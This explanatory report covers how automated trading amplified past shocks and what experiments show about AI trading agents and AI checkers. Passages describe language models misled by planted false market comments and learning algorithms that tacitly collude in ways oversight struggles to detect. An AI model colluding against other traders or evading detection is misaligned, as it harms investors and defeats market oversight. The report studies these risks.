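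Banks with different checkers can still warn one another. The Financial Stability Board encourages them to share information about incidents and near misses, for example through the industry's Information Sharing and Analysis Centres. But each bank would have to find out whether its own checker had the same weakness and arrange its own repair. A shared vendor can investigate and repair the weakness once for everyone, although a rushed repair could introduce a new fault at every bank.

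Which effect is stronger probably depends most on how quickly misuse is discovered. Victims of card fraud often complain within days, so a vendor can learn from the first bank's losses before most of the others suffer any, and pooled detection is likely to be the stronger effect. Bad loans may take a year to show up, and by then the gang could have borrowed from all 20 banks, so a shared checker is more likely to help the attacker in lending. A vendor could reduce that advantage by searching for weaknesses itself instead of waiting for losses. Gaming may be the hardest misuse to catch, because the borrowers' documents are genuine and look just like those of the good borrowers they imitate.

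## How automated trading and risk controls have amplified past shocks

The false tweet of 2013 moved share prices for only about five minutes because people soon learned it was untrue. A shock can do more damage when falling prices themselves give firms a reason to sell or stop trading. Firms limit their losses and borrowing, and automated systems enforce many of these limits. Each limit protects the firm that sets it, but if a fall in prices takes many firms past their limits together, their reactions push prices down further and take more firms past theirs.

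### How a fall in prices feeds on itself

Suppose 20 funds together hold €5 billion of the same shares. They bought the shares with €1 billion of their own capital and €4 billion of borrowed money, and their rules cap their holdings at five times their capital.

1. The price falls by 1%. The funds lose €50 million, so their capital drops to €950 million.
2. They may now hold only €4.75 billion of shares (five times €950 million), but they still have €4.95 billion. They have to sell €200 million.
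3. Other investors will take the extra shares only at a lower price. If each €100 million of sales lowers the price by 0.25%, it falls by another 0.5%.
4. That fall costs the funds more capital, and they have to sell again.

Let f be the further fall that each unit of fall causes, which is 0.5 here. If bad news first lowers the price by 2%, the funds' sales lower it by another 1%, then 0.5%, then 0.25% and so on. The falls add up to 4%, twice the original shock. In general:

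total fall = first shock × (1 + f + f² + f³ + …) = first shock / (1 − f)

The value of f depends on how much the funds must sell and how far each sale moves the price, known as its price impact. In the table, the funds' rules stay the same and only the price impact changes.

| Price fall from each €100 million of sales | f | Total fall after a 2% shock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10% | 0.2 | 2.5% |
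| 0.25% | 0.5 | 4% |
| 0.40% | 0.8 | 10% |
| 0.45% | 0.9 | 20% |
| 0.50% | 1 | no limit |

A small change in price impact makes little difference to the total fall when f is low, but a slight increase doubles the fall when f is already 0.8. When f reaches 1, each round of selling lowers the price by as much as the round before, and the price keeps falling until the funds have nothing left to sell, bargain hunters step in or the exchange halts trading. The formula treats f as fixed, but a real market may absorb small falls easily and then reach a level at which many limits apply at once.

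Price impact rises when liquidity shrinks. Liquidity is how easily people can trade without moving the price much. If half the usual buyers withdraw, each sale might lower the price twice as much. In the example, f would then rise from 0.5 to 1, even though none of the 20 funds had borrowed more or changed its rules.

A fund can estimate from past prices how often bad news causes a 2% fall, but f is much harder to estimate because it depends on what other firms own and when they will have to sell. Danielsson and Uthemann call the risk from bad news exogenous and the risk from market participants' reactions to one another endogenous. They warn that endogenous risk appears only in extreme stress, so measures based on past prices can seriously mislead anyone judging the stability of the whole system.

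### The hedge fund losses of August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most successful hedge funds in the world lost large sums within days. They used computer models to buy shares they expected to do well and sell short those they expected to do badly (selling borrowed shares to buy them back later for less). In such a portfolio, gains and losses from general market movements should roughly cancel out. Yet one Goldman Sachs fund reportedly lost more than 30% of its value in a week.

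The funds kept their positions secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind. Each day it bought the previous day's worst-performing US shares and sold short the best. They assumed it held €8 of bought and shorted shares combined for every €1 of capital.

| Day in August 2007 | Simulated strategy | S&P 500 share index |
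| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday 6 | +2.0% | +2.4% |
| Tuesday 7 | −4.6% | +0.6% |
| Wednesday 8 | −11.3% | +1.4% |
| Thursday 9 | −11.4% | −3.0% |
| Friday 10 | +23.7% | 0.0% |

The strategy lost heavily on Tuesday and Wednesday while the market rose. Khandani and Lo concluded that at least one large fund was probably selling in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and its purchases raised the prices of shares they had sold short. Those funds lost money and cut their positions, by choice or because their lenders' limits required it. These cuts, which Khandani and Lo call "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous", caused further losses.

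Friday's rebound is the best evidence for this account. If the funds' models had stopped working, there would have been no obvious reason for prices to return most of the way within a day. The rebound also meant that the funds that had cut their risk lost the most. A fund that kept the simulated positions all week would have lost 1.7%, while one that halved them on Thursday night would have lost about 13.6%.

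The funds held similar shares without having agreed to, because they searched the same historical data for patterns and many used risk models from the same few suppliers. This form of model monoculture made their losses coincide even though each fund held hundreds of different shares.

Borrowing made the overlap more dangerous. As more money went into such strategies, the simulated strategy's average return before borrowing fell from 0.57% a day in 1998 to 0.13% in 2007. To match what a fund earned in 1998 with €2 of positions for each €1 of capital, a fund in 2007 would have needed about €9. Khandani and Lo found no discernible damage to the same strategy in August 1998, when a crisis at the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management shook bond markets. They suggest that these strategies used less capital and less borrowing at the time, and that fewer firms ran them alongside bond trading.

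A second paper with the same main title, by Khandani and Lo (2008), used records of individual trades to study liquidity. It simulated a market maker, a trader who stands ready to buy from sellers and sell to buyers. The simulated market maker lost money that week but made money before and after, so Khandani and Lo concluded that real market makers had temporarily withdrawn capital, starting on 8 August. If so, both parts of f rose together, because funds had more to sell and each sale moved prices further.

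This evidence is still indirect, and Khandani and Lo ask readers to be sceptical of it. In 2007, they wrote that some people in the industry already knew what had happened. By 2008, they thought even those directly involved might not have understood the wider situation. Each fund knew its own positions and losses, but not how many others were about to sell the same shares.

### When many checks stop trading at once

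A firm can also make a price fall worse by stopping its trading. Suppose 20 trading firms stand ready to buy a share, and a €10 million sale lowers its price by 0.5% when all of them are present. Each firm has an automated check that stops its trading if the price drops 3% within a few minutes, because a sudden drop may come from a faulty data feed. This precaution is sensible for one firm, but once the price has fallen 3%, all 20 firms stop trading together and the next seller finds no buyer at any ordinary price.

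If instead only four firms set their limit at 3% and the others stop at various larger falls, the 16 remaining firms still buy, and the next €10 million sale lowers the price by about 0.63%. Every check works as designed in both cases. The harm in the first case comes from the firms having chosen the same limit, which no firm could discover by testing its own check.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

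Many separate checks halted trading at almost the same time on 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversee US securities and futures markets respectively, investigated and released their joint findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. MarketWatch published an edited summary in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

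The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500. Investors were already nervous about Greek debt. By 2:30 p.m., the value of waiting orders to buy E-Minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. Two minutes later, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion.

The group used an algorithm set to sell at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It had sold a position of that size before, partly by hand and partly with algorithms that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell. This time the algorithm sold all 75,000 in about 20 minutes.

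High-frequency trading firms, which use computers to trade rapidly and hold positions only briefly, were probably among the first buyers. They soon began to sell what they had bought, largely to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. An algorithm that measured only volume could not distinguish this trading from strong demand. If other traders passed 10,000 contracts back and forth, its target for the next minute would rise by 900.

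By 2:45 p.m., waiting buy orders had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's $6 billion. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange's operator, CME, said that several traders' sales of 1,100 contracts had lowered the price by 12.75 points in about half a second. The drop was about 1.2%. At that price, the contracts were also worth about $58 million, which would have been small relative to the morning's buy orders.

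The exchange's software then automatically stopped trading for five seconds because further trades could have taken the price outside a set range. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction set the price at which the market reopened. Buyers returned, and the price stabilised and began to rise.

The mutual fund group's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51 p.m. It had sold about 35,000 of its roughly 75,000 contracts during the fall, so it must have sold the other 40,000 or so while prices were rising. The size of the order can't explain the crash by itself, because the market could absorb those later sales once enough buyers were present.

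### The second collapse, in individual shares

As the futures recovered, trading in many individual shares broke down. Automated systems at many of the firms that normally buy and sell these shares had paused when prices moved beyond preset limits. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real or the result of bad data, how much risk their firms had already taken and whether exchanges might later cancel trades. Some firms also feared that there had been a disaster they had not yet heard about.

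Many firms then offered to trade less or at worse prices, and a significant number withdrew from trading. Those that went back to trading by hand could follow only some of their usual shares because volume had risen almost tenfold. Firms that usually filled small investors' orders themselves sent most of them to the exchanges instead. Meanwhile, falling prices triggered stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once a price drops to a certain level.

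Some shares had no ordinary buyers left, so sell orders were matched with one-cent placeholder bids that market makers kept to satisfy exchange rules. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels, and exchanges later cancelled these trades. But over 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10% of their earlier price, and most prices were back to normal by about 3:00 p.m.

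The two pauses had opposite effects because only the exchange's halt stopped buyers and sellers together, which gave both sides time to place new orders. The firms' own pauses removed buyers while sell orders kept arriving. The joint report says that one firm's withdrawal may not matter much, but that a liquidity crisis can develop if many firms withdraw at the same time.

### The dispute over what caused the crash

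In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined the role of high-frequency traders. They used records of every E-Mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, including account identifiers. They identified high-frequency traders from their behaviour on the earlier days, then tested whether the relationship between price changes and these traders' purchases and sales differed during the crash.

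They found no change in that relationship as prices fell. High-frequency traders kept trading in their usual way, which left them little room to absorb the 75,000 contracts the mutual fund group wanted to sell. Across the four days, high-frequency traders and slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts.

High-frequency traders also tended to buy just before the price rose, which suggests that they reacted to news faster than others. Slower market makers normally bought as prices fell, but their behaviour changed during the crash, while the high-frequency traders' did not. A bank could therefore miss the danger if it tested only whether a trading algorithm behaved the same way in a crisis as in calm markets, because the high-frequency traders would have passed that test.

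This result is not fully independent of the official account, because the joint report drew partly on an early version of the same research, and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. The data cover only futures, so they can't show how firms behaved in the second collapse.

Others have questioned the emphasis on the mutual fund group's algorithm. Kirilenko and colleagues report that Nanex, the market research firm that analysed the 2013 tweet, argued that the algorithm never placed orders that would trade immediately at the available price. If so, it would have waited for buyers rather than pushing the price down. But Menkveld and Yueshen studied the seller's trades and found that about half of its orders were market orders, which do trade immediately. They thought the normal link between the prices of the E-Mini and a fund tracking the same index might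 have broken.

*The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, published by the US securities industry's trade association, SIFMA, lists spoofing among the main causes, along with the large sale and the withdrawal of electronic traders. These explanations are compatible, because spoofing could have weakened the market and the large sale could then have overwhelmed it. The disagreement is mainly about what caused the first shock. There is much stronger evidence that disappearing liquidity made it worse.

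### Knight Capital's missing stop

By contrast, no automated check stopped a faulty system at the trading firm Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

Knight was installing new code on the program's eight servers. A technician missed one of them, and nobody checked the work. That server still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code had counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled an order, but in 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere without retesting the old code. The new software also reused a setting that had once switched the old code on.

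When the market opened, 212 small customer orders reached the eighth server and activated the old code. The code kept sending orders because it no longer received confirmation that the customers' orders had been filled, even though another part of Knight's system had recorded this. In about 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

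From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent 97 automated emails to a group of staff, each mentioning the program and an error that named the old code. Nobody acted on these warnings in the hour and a half before the market opened. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them when they arrived.

Soon after the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Knight's unwanted positions eventually exceeded 3,000 times that amount. But the monitoring tool could not block orders, raised no automatic alarm and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy and gave inaccurate reports.

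Staff then made matters worse by trying to fix the problem. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which left the old code active on those too. They had no written procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

In its earlier reviews, Knight had mostly listed its controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if this program malfunctioned. In October 2011, a trading desk lost nearly $7.5 million after it mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market. Knight fixed that system but didn't consider whether other systems could send faulty orders. It later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges over the 2012 failure, according to an SEC press release (2013).

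Knight's faulty orders moved prices in ways that hurt other firms and sometimes helped them. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. But Knight bore most of the damage, because other firms were not running the same faulty program. A software error can spread much further when thousands of firms install it, as happened with the CrowdStrike update of 2024.

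The Knight failure and the flash crash together make it hard to say whether a firm should have more automatic stops or fewer. Knight needed a stop that would disconnect a single malfunctioning program, which would have taken little liquidity from other firms. In the 2010 flash crash, stops responded to a market-wide price move that nearly every firm could see at once. Stops at different firms are less likely to trigger together if each reacts to its own firm's unusual behaviour rather than to a price they all share.

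### From trading algorithms to AI checkers

These episodes show that sensible precautions at individual firms can make a shock larger when many firms take them at once, and that automation leaves people little time to intervene. None of the episodes involved one AI model approving another's error. The hedge funds in 2007 used statistical models to choose shares, the 2010 algorithm followed a simple volume rule, and Knight's program ran obsolete code.

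Suppose the 20 trading firms replace one of those precautions, their fixed 3% limits, with an AI checker that classifies sudden price moves as real or as data errors. If they all use the same model, it may classify a real but unusual fall as an error at every firm, and all 20 would stop buying. Their old limits might have been cruder, but at least some would probably have differed.

A good checker could also shorten a crisis. In 2010, staff had to examine their data and positions before restarting trading. A checker that correctly confirmed the prices within seconds might have brought buyers back before sell orders reached the one-cent bids. Sharing the same model would then help, because every firm would return quickly. Which outcome is more likely depends on how well the checker handles rare conditions, for which its developers have the fewest examples.

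Danielsson (2026), in the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, expects financial firms to learn to trust an AI model on ordinary days and then depend on it in a crisis, when it is least reliable. Danielsson also expects firms with the same model to sell together. An AI system might instead judge that a shock is manageable and keep buying, which would steady the market. But if one system withdraws, others may treat the resulting price move as a reason to follow, even without communicating.

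Danielsson thinks people are more varied than shared models, and so more likely to steady a market. The earlier cases only partly support this. People ran the hedge funds that sold together in 2007, and people decided to keep their firms out of the market in 2010 after the automated systems had paused.

Markets have fallen sharply at times since firms began using modern AI. On 5 August 2024, Japan's Nikkei 225 share index fell by 12.4%, its worst day since 1987, and regained more than two thirds of the loss the next day. Many investors had borrowed cheaply in yen to buy other assets, and they sold when a rise in the yen made their debts more expensive to repay. This looks much like the forced selling of 2007, but nobody has shown that AI started it or made it worse. Danielsson's slides, updated in August 2026, link technology to the crash of 1987, the losses of 2007 and several recent flash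 crashes, but do not attribute any of them to modern AI.

To prove that AI checkers had contributed to such a fall, investigators would need the checkers' inputs and verdicts as well as trading records. Trading records could show that 20 firms stopped buying within the same second, but not whether a shared model caused them to stop or each firm reacted separately to the same price. However, many banks keep no logs of their generative models.

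## What experiments show about AI agents in markets

Researchers can avoid the limits of real trading records by building artificial markets, where they control what each trader sees and record everything it does. In these experiments, language models copied other traders less than people did, but the models made mistakes together when they all read the same false information. Some simpler algorithms also learned to collude. No published experiment appears to have used AI checkers to supervise the traders.

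### How far AI agents trade on their own

Large firms say they do not yet let AI trade without human supervision. The Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body that develops standards for wholesale markets, drew on discussions with practitioners for its February 2026 review, *AI in Trading*. The review reports that firms mostly use AI in small parts of larger trading systems, for example to forecast prices or choose an exchange. Before an order reaches the market, it has to pass limits on price, size and the firm's total position, and these limits do not rely on AI. The review found no sign of generative AI in direct trading and no AI in the controls, where an AI checker would sit.

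Sarah Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech on 30 June, that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. The speech cites the FMSB review for this, so the two count as one piece of evidence. The Financial Stability Board reported the same month that banks were more cautious about using AI for core financial decisions than for operations and risk management.

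Newer industry reports agree. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, found in November that traders expected to keep their jobs for a while, partly because an agent might go rogue. Barnes (2026), in *FILS US 2026*, reported that firms preparing for a trading conference said they made only limited live use of AI in core trading, but warned that firms may be building more than they discuss in public.

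Individual investors have moved faster. In late September, the US broker Robinhood began offering trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). Customers choose a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and tell it in plain English what to do, such as check the market every morning and trade if certain conditions hold. Robinhood is offering one of the cheaper models free until the end of the year, which may lead many customers to pick it.

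More than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for agents through an earlier, more technical version. Roberts reports that agents transact on the platform nearly 30 million times a day, which would be about 200 times per account. Many of these transactions are probably not trades. In the Chinese-language report *睡着觉也能炒股？*, 卜 calls them "operations", which could include price lookups. Roberts says customers can choose to require human approval, while 卜 says agents need it for every trade by default. Without figures on how many customers keep that default, it is unclear how many agents trade on their own.

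### Do AI agents follow the crowd?

In economics, herding means that traders ignore their own information and copy others. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve paper, tested language models for herding by repeating an experiment that the economists Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London.

In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Traders take turns to buy one unit, sell one or do nothing. Each trader receives a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad, which is right 70% of the time. Everyone can see the earlier trades and the price, which starts at 50. Before receiving a signal, traders say what they would do in response to each colour, so the researchers can tell whether the signal affects their decisions.

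In the first of two main versions, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so traders always do best by following their own signals. In the second, the price adjusts too slowly because the market maker who sets it thinks there is probably no news, so copying a run of earlier traders can be profitable.

Hansen and Lee used four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. The table compares the models' average results with those of the professionals.

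| Share of decisions | Professionals | Language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the private signal, first version | 46% | 61% |
| Followed the private signal, second version | 51% | 97% |
| Made the same trade whatever the signal | about 20% | 0% to 9% |

When the models ignored their signals, they traded against the crowd because they misvalued the asset. In nearly two thirds of their explanations, they based its value on their own signal alone, putting it at 70 after good news and 30 after bad. In one case, earlier sales had lowered the price to 15.52, and a model with a bad signal decided to buy because it valued the asset at 30. If the price correctly reflected the earlier trades, the additional bad signal meant the asset was worth only about 7.

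The models' independence was therefore partly a failure to learn from others, and a firm that wants higher profits may try to correct it. Hansen and Lee told the models when copying others would be profitable. With this advice, the models in the second version of the experiment herded in 47% of their decisions, up from none, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Real firms can't give their agents such reliable advice, but they can train them to give more weight to other people's trades.

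Hansen and Lee also changed the colours of the signals. When green meant good news and red meant bad, the average results hardly changed. When they reversed these meanings, Claude 3.5 made the wrong trade every time, even though the instructions explained the colours. Claude 3.7 was unaffected. The copies of Claude 3.5 all made this mistake independently, so it was a shared error rather than herding.

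This difference makes the main result less reassuring. Each trader in the experiment received its own signal, so bad luck would rarely mislead them all. But agents that follow their own information can still sell together if they all read the same news.

Other experiments suggest that language models are more easily swayed by opinions they read than by other traders' orders. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes one study in which models copied analysts' ratings that researchers had put in their instructions. In another, TwinMarket, up to 1,000 simulated investors spread optimistic beliefs to one another until price bubbles formed. Hansen and Lee's models saw other agents' trades but not their opinions, which may be one reason those models herded so little.

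Information about an asset's true value also seems to matter. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues used a classic experiment in which human traders often create bubbles and crashes, testing both markets with copies of a single model and markets in which several models competed. According to Hansen and Lee, the models tended to keep prices near the asset's true value. But the models could calculate that value because they had full information about dividends and interest rates, while buyers of real shares have to guess future dividends.

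### The same traders can steady a market or upset it

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* reports simulations in which the outcome depended heavily on whether shared information was right. The simulated market had one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders bought and sold at random. The others were copies of one language model, which received a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value. The researchers gradually increased the copies' share of the market and measured the average gap between the price and the true value.

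With honest information, the gap shrank as the models' share grew. When the models did all the trading, the gap was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet had the highest scores of the three on general tests, but it left the largest gap because it placed smaller orders when the price was wrong.

The researchers then gave every model eight market comments in each round, all claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. If the price is 100 and the estimate is correctly 120, a model should buy. But a model that believes 120 is 25% too high will value the asset at 96 and sell. This time the gap grew with the models' share of trading, and when they did all the trading it was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders moved the price towards the true value, compared with 54% of Haiku's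 and 68% of Gemini's. With harmless comments, all of the three models' orders did.

These figures probably exaggerate how easily false news misleads models. The comments also told the models to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly tested whether they followed instructions. The researchers ran each combination only three times.

Each market contained only one model family, so the experiment does not show whether a mix of models would have coped better. The researchers also compared the decisions of seven models in 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between price and value, then measured how similar the remaining parts were across models. If many such models traded together, averaging their remaining behaviour would cancel out only about half the variance seen in a single model, however many joined.

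Similarity rose with capability but not clearly with a shared developer, so the researchers conclude that using more providers would not address the main cause of correlated trading. Other studies' findings on test questions make this plausible, but the evidence here is limited. The seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so one unusual model could greatly affect the result.

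Similar instructions can also make agents trade alike. Lopez Lira, in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, simulated a stock market with language models as traders. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, similar prompts produced correlated behaviour that could affect the market's stability. Firms using different models could therefore trade alike if they copied the same published prompt, and the same model might behave differently at two firms that gave it different goals.

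### How algorithms learn to collude

AI traders can also act together because it is profitable. Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated traders that use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most. Nobody told these traders to collude, and they did not communicate. The review *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that they learned to react too little to their private information, which kept their profits above the competitive level.

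An example shows why buying less can be more profitable. Suppose a share is worth €12 more than its price, and two algorithms both have this information. Every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by €1, and both pay the final price.

| Shares bought | Rise in price | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 each (competing) | €8 | €16,000 each |
| 3,000 each (colluding) | €6 | €18,000 each |
| 4,500 by one, 3,000 by the other | €7.50 | €20,250 and €13,500 |

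If both algorithms hold back, they earn more, but the price reflects only half of the good news, so other investors trade at a less accurate price. Each algorithm could earn an extra €2,250 by abandoning this restraint once while the other holds back, but Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two mechanisms that keep such traders cautious.

The first mechanism is the threat of punishment. If one algorithm buys 4,500 shares, the other can see the unusual price and go back to competing. The algorithm that deviated then earns €2,000 less in every later round than it would have by colluding, so its gain disappears within two rounds. This mechanism works only if prices are not too efficient and the gap between what informed and uninformed traders know is not too large, partly because traders cannot see each other's orders and must recognise a deviation from its effect on the price.

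In 36% of the simulations in Frick (2026), *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, the algorithms learned such threats, with punishments that made it unprofitable to depart from collusion for one period. The simulations modelled two firms that set the prices of goods, not traders.

The second mechanism is a shared learning bias, which the review calls "artificial stupidity". An algorithm that learns by trial and error may drop a bold strategy after an unlucky loss and never discover that it is usually profitable. If a cautious strategy does well by luck, the algorithm will use it again and correct its estimate. Bold orders lose more when luck is bad, so the algorithm is more likely to drop them. When all the traders learn this way, they can all become too cautious and earn higher profits, as if they had agreed to hold back. This mechanism doesn't depend on threats, and it persists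 even in efficient markets.

Collusion therefore differs from both herding and an ordinary shared error, although all three can make agents trade alike.

| Behaviour | What the agents do | Do they need to observe one another? | Who usually loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Herding | Ignore their own information and copy earlier trades | Yes | Those who copy a mistaken crowd |
| Shared error | Misread the same information in the same way | No | The agents themselves, and others if prices move |
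| Collusion through punishment | Hold back because breaking ranks would cost them later | Yes, at least through prices | Other traders |
| Collusion through learning bias | Hold back because they all learned to be too cautious | No | Other traders |

The last row describes a profitable shared error. An AI checker that looks for losses or broken limits would find nothing to flag, because each firm's trades are small, make money and look legal. To find the error, someone would have to compare several firms' trades with the information the firms had at the time.

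Dou, Goldstein and Ji's traders were much simpler than language models, so the result does not show that Robinhood's agents would collude. Dou and Goldstein have more recently considered AI traders that plan ahead. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), such traders could coordinate to exploit investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall.

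Officials have raised concerns about AI trading agents, though they were describing possible effects rather than observed ones. Adrian (2026) warned in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* that agentic trading might promote collusion that regulators would struggle to detect. In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, raised the same possibility, along with greater volatility and threats to liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The committee also examined how markets might react if many agents responded to similar information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

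### How far simulated markets resemble real ones

The experiments provide better evidence about agents' decisions than about prices. Real models made the mistakes, such as Claude 3.5 misreading reversed colours and Sonnet selling after false comments, but the size of the resulting price moves depended on rules that the researchers chose.

In the simulated market with false comments, the price moves in proportion to the average order per trader. If 200 agents each sell ten shares, the price falls no further than if 100 do. In a real market, twice as many shares would need buyers. The simulated market maker also never withdraws, although many real ones did in the flash crash of 2010. Both simplifications could make the simulation understate the danger. It could also overstate the danger, because when language models do all the trading, no better-informed investor buys shares when they are cheap.

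Most of these experiments also leave out borrowing, so falling prices never force anyone to sell. Hansen and Lee's traders buy or sell one unit at a time and cannot go bankrupt. The models in the other simulation have limited cash and shares, but they all start with the same amounts and reach their limits at similar times. The researchers say this is the main source of correlated behaviour in the market that would remain even if the models came from different families. Real firms have different holdings, which should make their trades less alike, but many also have loans that can force them to sell at once.

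A language model asked to trade through a past crash may have read how it ended, which could make its decisions look better than they would be in a new crisis. Invented assets avoid this problem, but the models may still have read about the experiment itself, because Cipriani and Guarino published theirs in 2009, long before Hansen and Lee tested the models. The models repeatedly failed to use the trading history, which suggests they were not simply reciting the published answer.

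Models also change faster than researchers can test them. The problem with reversed colours had disappeared in Claude 3.7, and Robinhood's customers can now use much newer models than either version. A particular mistake may disappear before many firms adopt agents. The tendency of capable models to behave alike is less likely to disappear, because it grew with capability in the models tested.

*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), a version of the study by Henning and colleagues, concludes that markets of language models do not resemble human ones and should not replace them in research. To learn how people would react to AI traders in a mixed market, researchers would therefore need to include human traders.

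The simulations help show what can happen in markets and why, but they don't provide a basis for estimating how often it will happen or how far prices will fall. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) likewise describes flash crashes caused by agents with similar models only as "mechanistically plausible".

Data from live markets could show more than experiments alone. Researchers can already measure herding, for example by testing whether more traders buy the same share than independent choices would explain. But *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that had applied such measures to live agents, and none that recorded coordination across firms in a live market. A broker such as Robinhood could start measuring herding among agents, because it knows which accounts belong to them and should be able to see which model each agent uses.

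### A market with AI checkers

The study closest to a test of supervised AI traders used fixed rules as the safeguard. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) measured how language models traded in various situations, then simulated hundreds of agents that made decisions in the same way. Adding 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. Automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the model removed this effect. This supports the FMSB's preference for controls that do not rely on AI, but it does not show how well an AI checker would have worked.

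A direct test could simulate 20 firms with identical trading agents and change only how each firm checks its trades.

| Check at the 20 firms | What the comparison would show |
| --- | --- |
| None | How the agents behave without supervision |
| Fixed limits on losses and order sizes | Whether an AI checker improves on a simple rule |
| A copy of the trading model | How many mistakes pass because trader and checker share them |
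| One different model, the same at every firm | Whether a checker that differs from the trader is enough if all firms share it |
| Different models at different firms | Whether variety among checkers prevents simultaneous mistakes |

The AI checkers would need to be about equally accurate when tested alone. Otherwise, different models might do well only because some of them were more accurate. Each arrangement should also run twice, once with checkers that read the same news as the traders and once with checkers that have a separate source. If all the agents sell because of the same false comments, a different model that reads those comments may approve the sales too.

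The shocks should include true bad news, a false report and a faulty price feed, because each calls for a different response. A firm may be right to sell after true bad news, but it should ignore the false report and pause trading if its prices are wrong. The researchers could then count both the bad trades the checkers passed and the good trades they blocked, since a checker that blocked every trade would pass no bad ones. The market should include borrowed money and market makers that can withdraw, so that the researchers can see whether the checkers make a crash deeper or shorter.

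A project already under way could provide the setting for such a test. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, announced it on 4 June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which the central banks will compare language models with rule-based programs as portfolio managers. They want to learn what makes the agents' decisions more or less correlated. According to a BIS poster, they will also examine amplification under stress and test interventions. The announcement contained no results, and neither document mentions AI checkers.

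## How a firm can make its checks more independent

A bank can find out whether its checker repeats its drafting model's mistakes without waiting for market experiments. It can bring in evidence the drafting model did not use, add checks that don't involve a language model, and have people test a sample of what both models accepted.

Suppose the bakery's ordinary revenue fell from €1,000,000 to €970,000, and it sold a building for €150,000. Both models add the €150,000 to the €970,000, get €1,120,000 and accept the statement that revenue grew by 12%, although ordinary revenue fell by 3%.

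### A different source of evidence

The loan file also contains the bakery's tax return, which lists sales separately from the building. The bank can catch the error by comparing the stated €1,120,000 with the €970,000 of sales on the return. This works because the figure on the return does not depend on how either model interpreted the accounts. A checker from another company that reads only the accounts may misread the same confusing page in the same way.

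Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much evidence matters by changing only what a judge could see. They tested three judge models, scoring each by averaging the share of faulty items it flagged and the share of correct items it left alone, so guessing would score 50%. On one set of labelled claims, the judges scored 56.5% to 58.7% without the source text and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. The worst judge with the source beat the best judge without it by almost 19 points, even though the most expensive model cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

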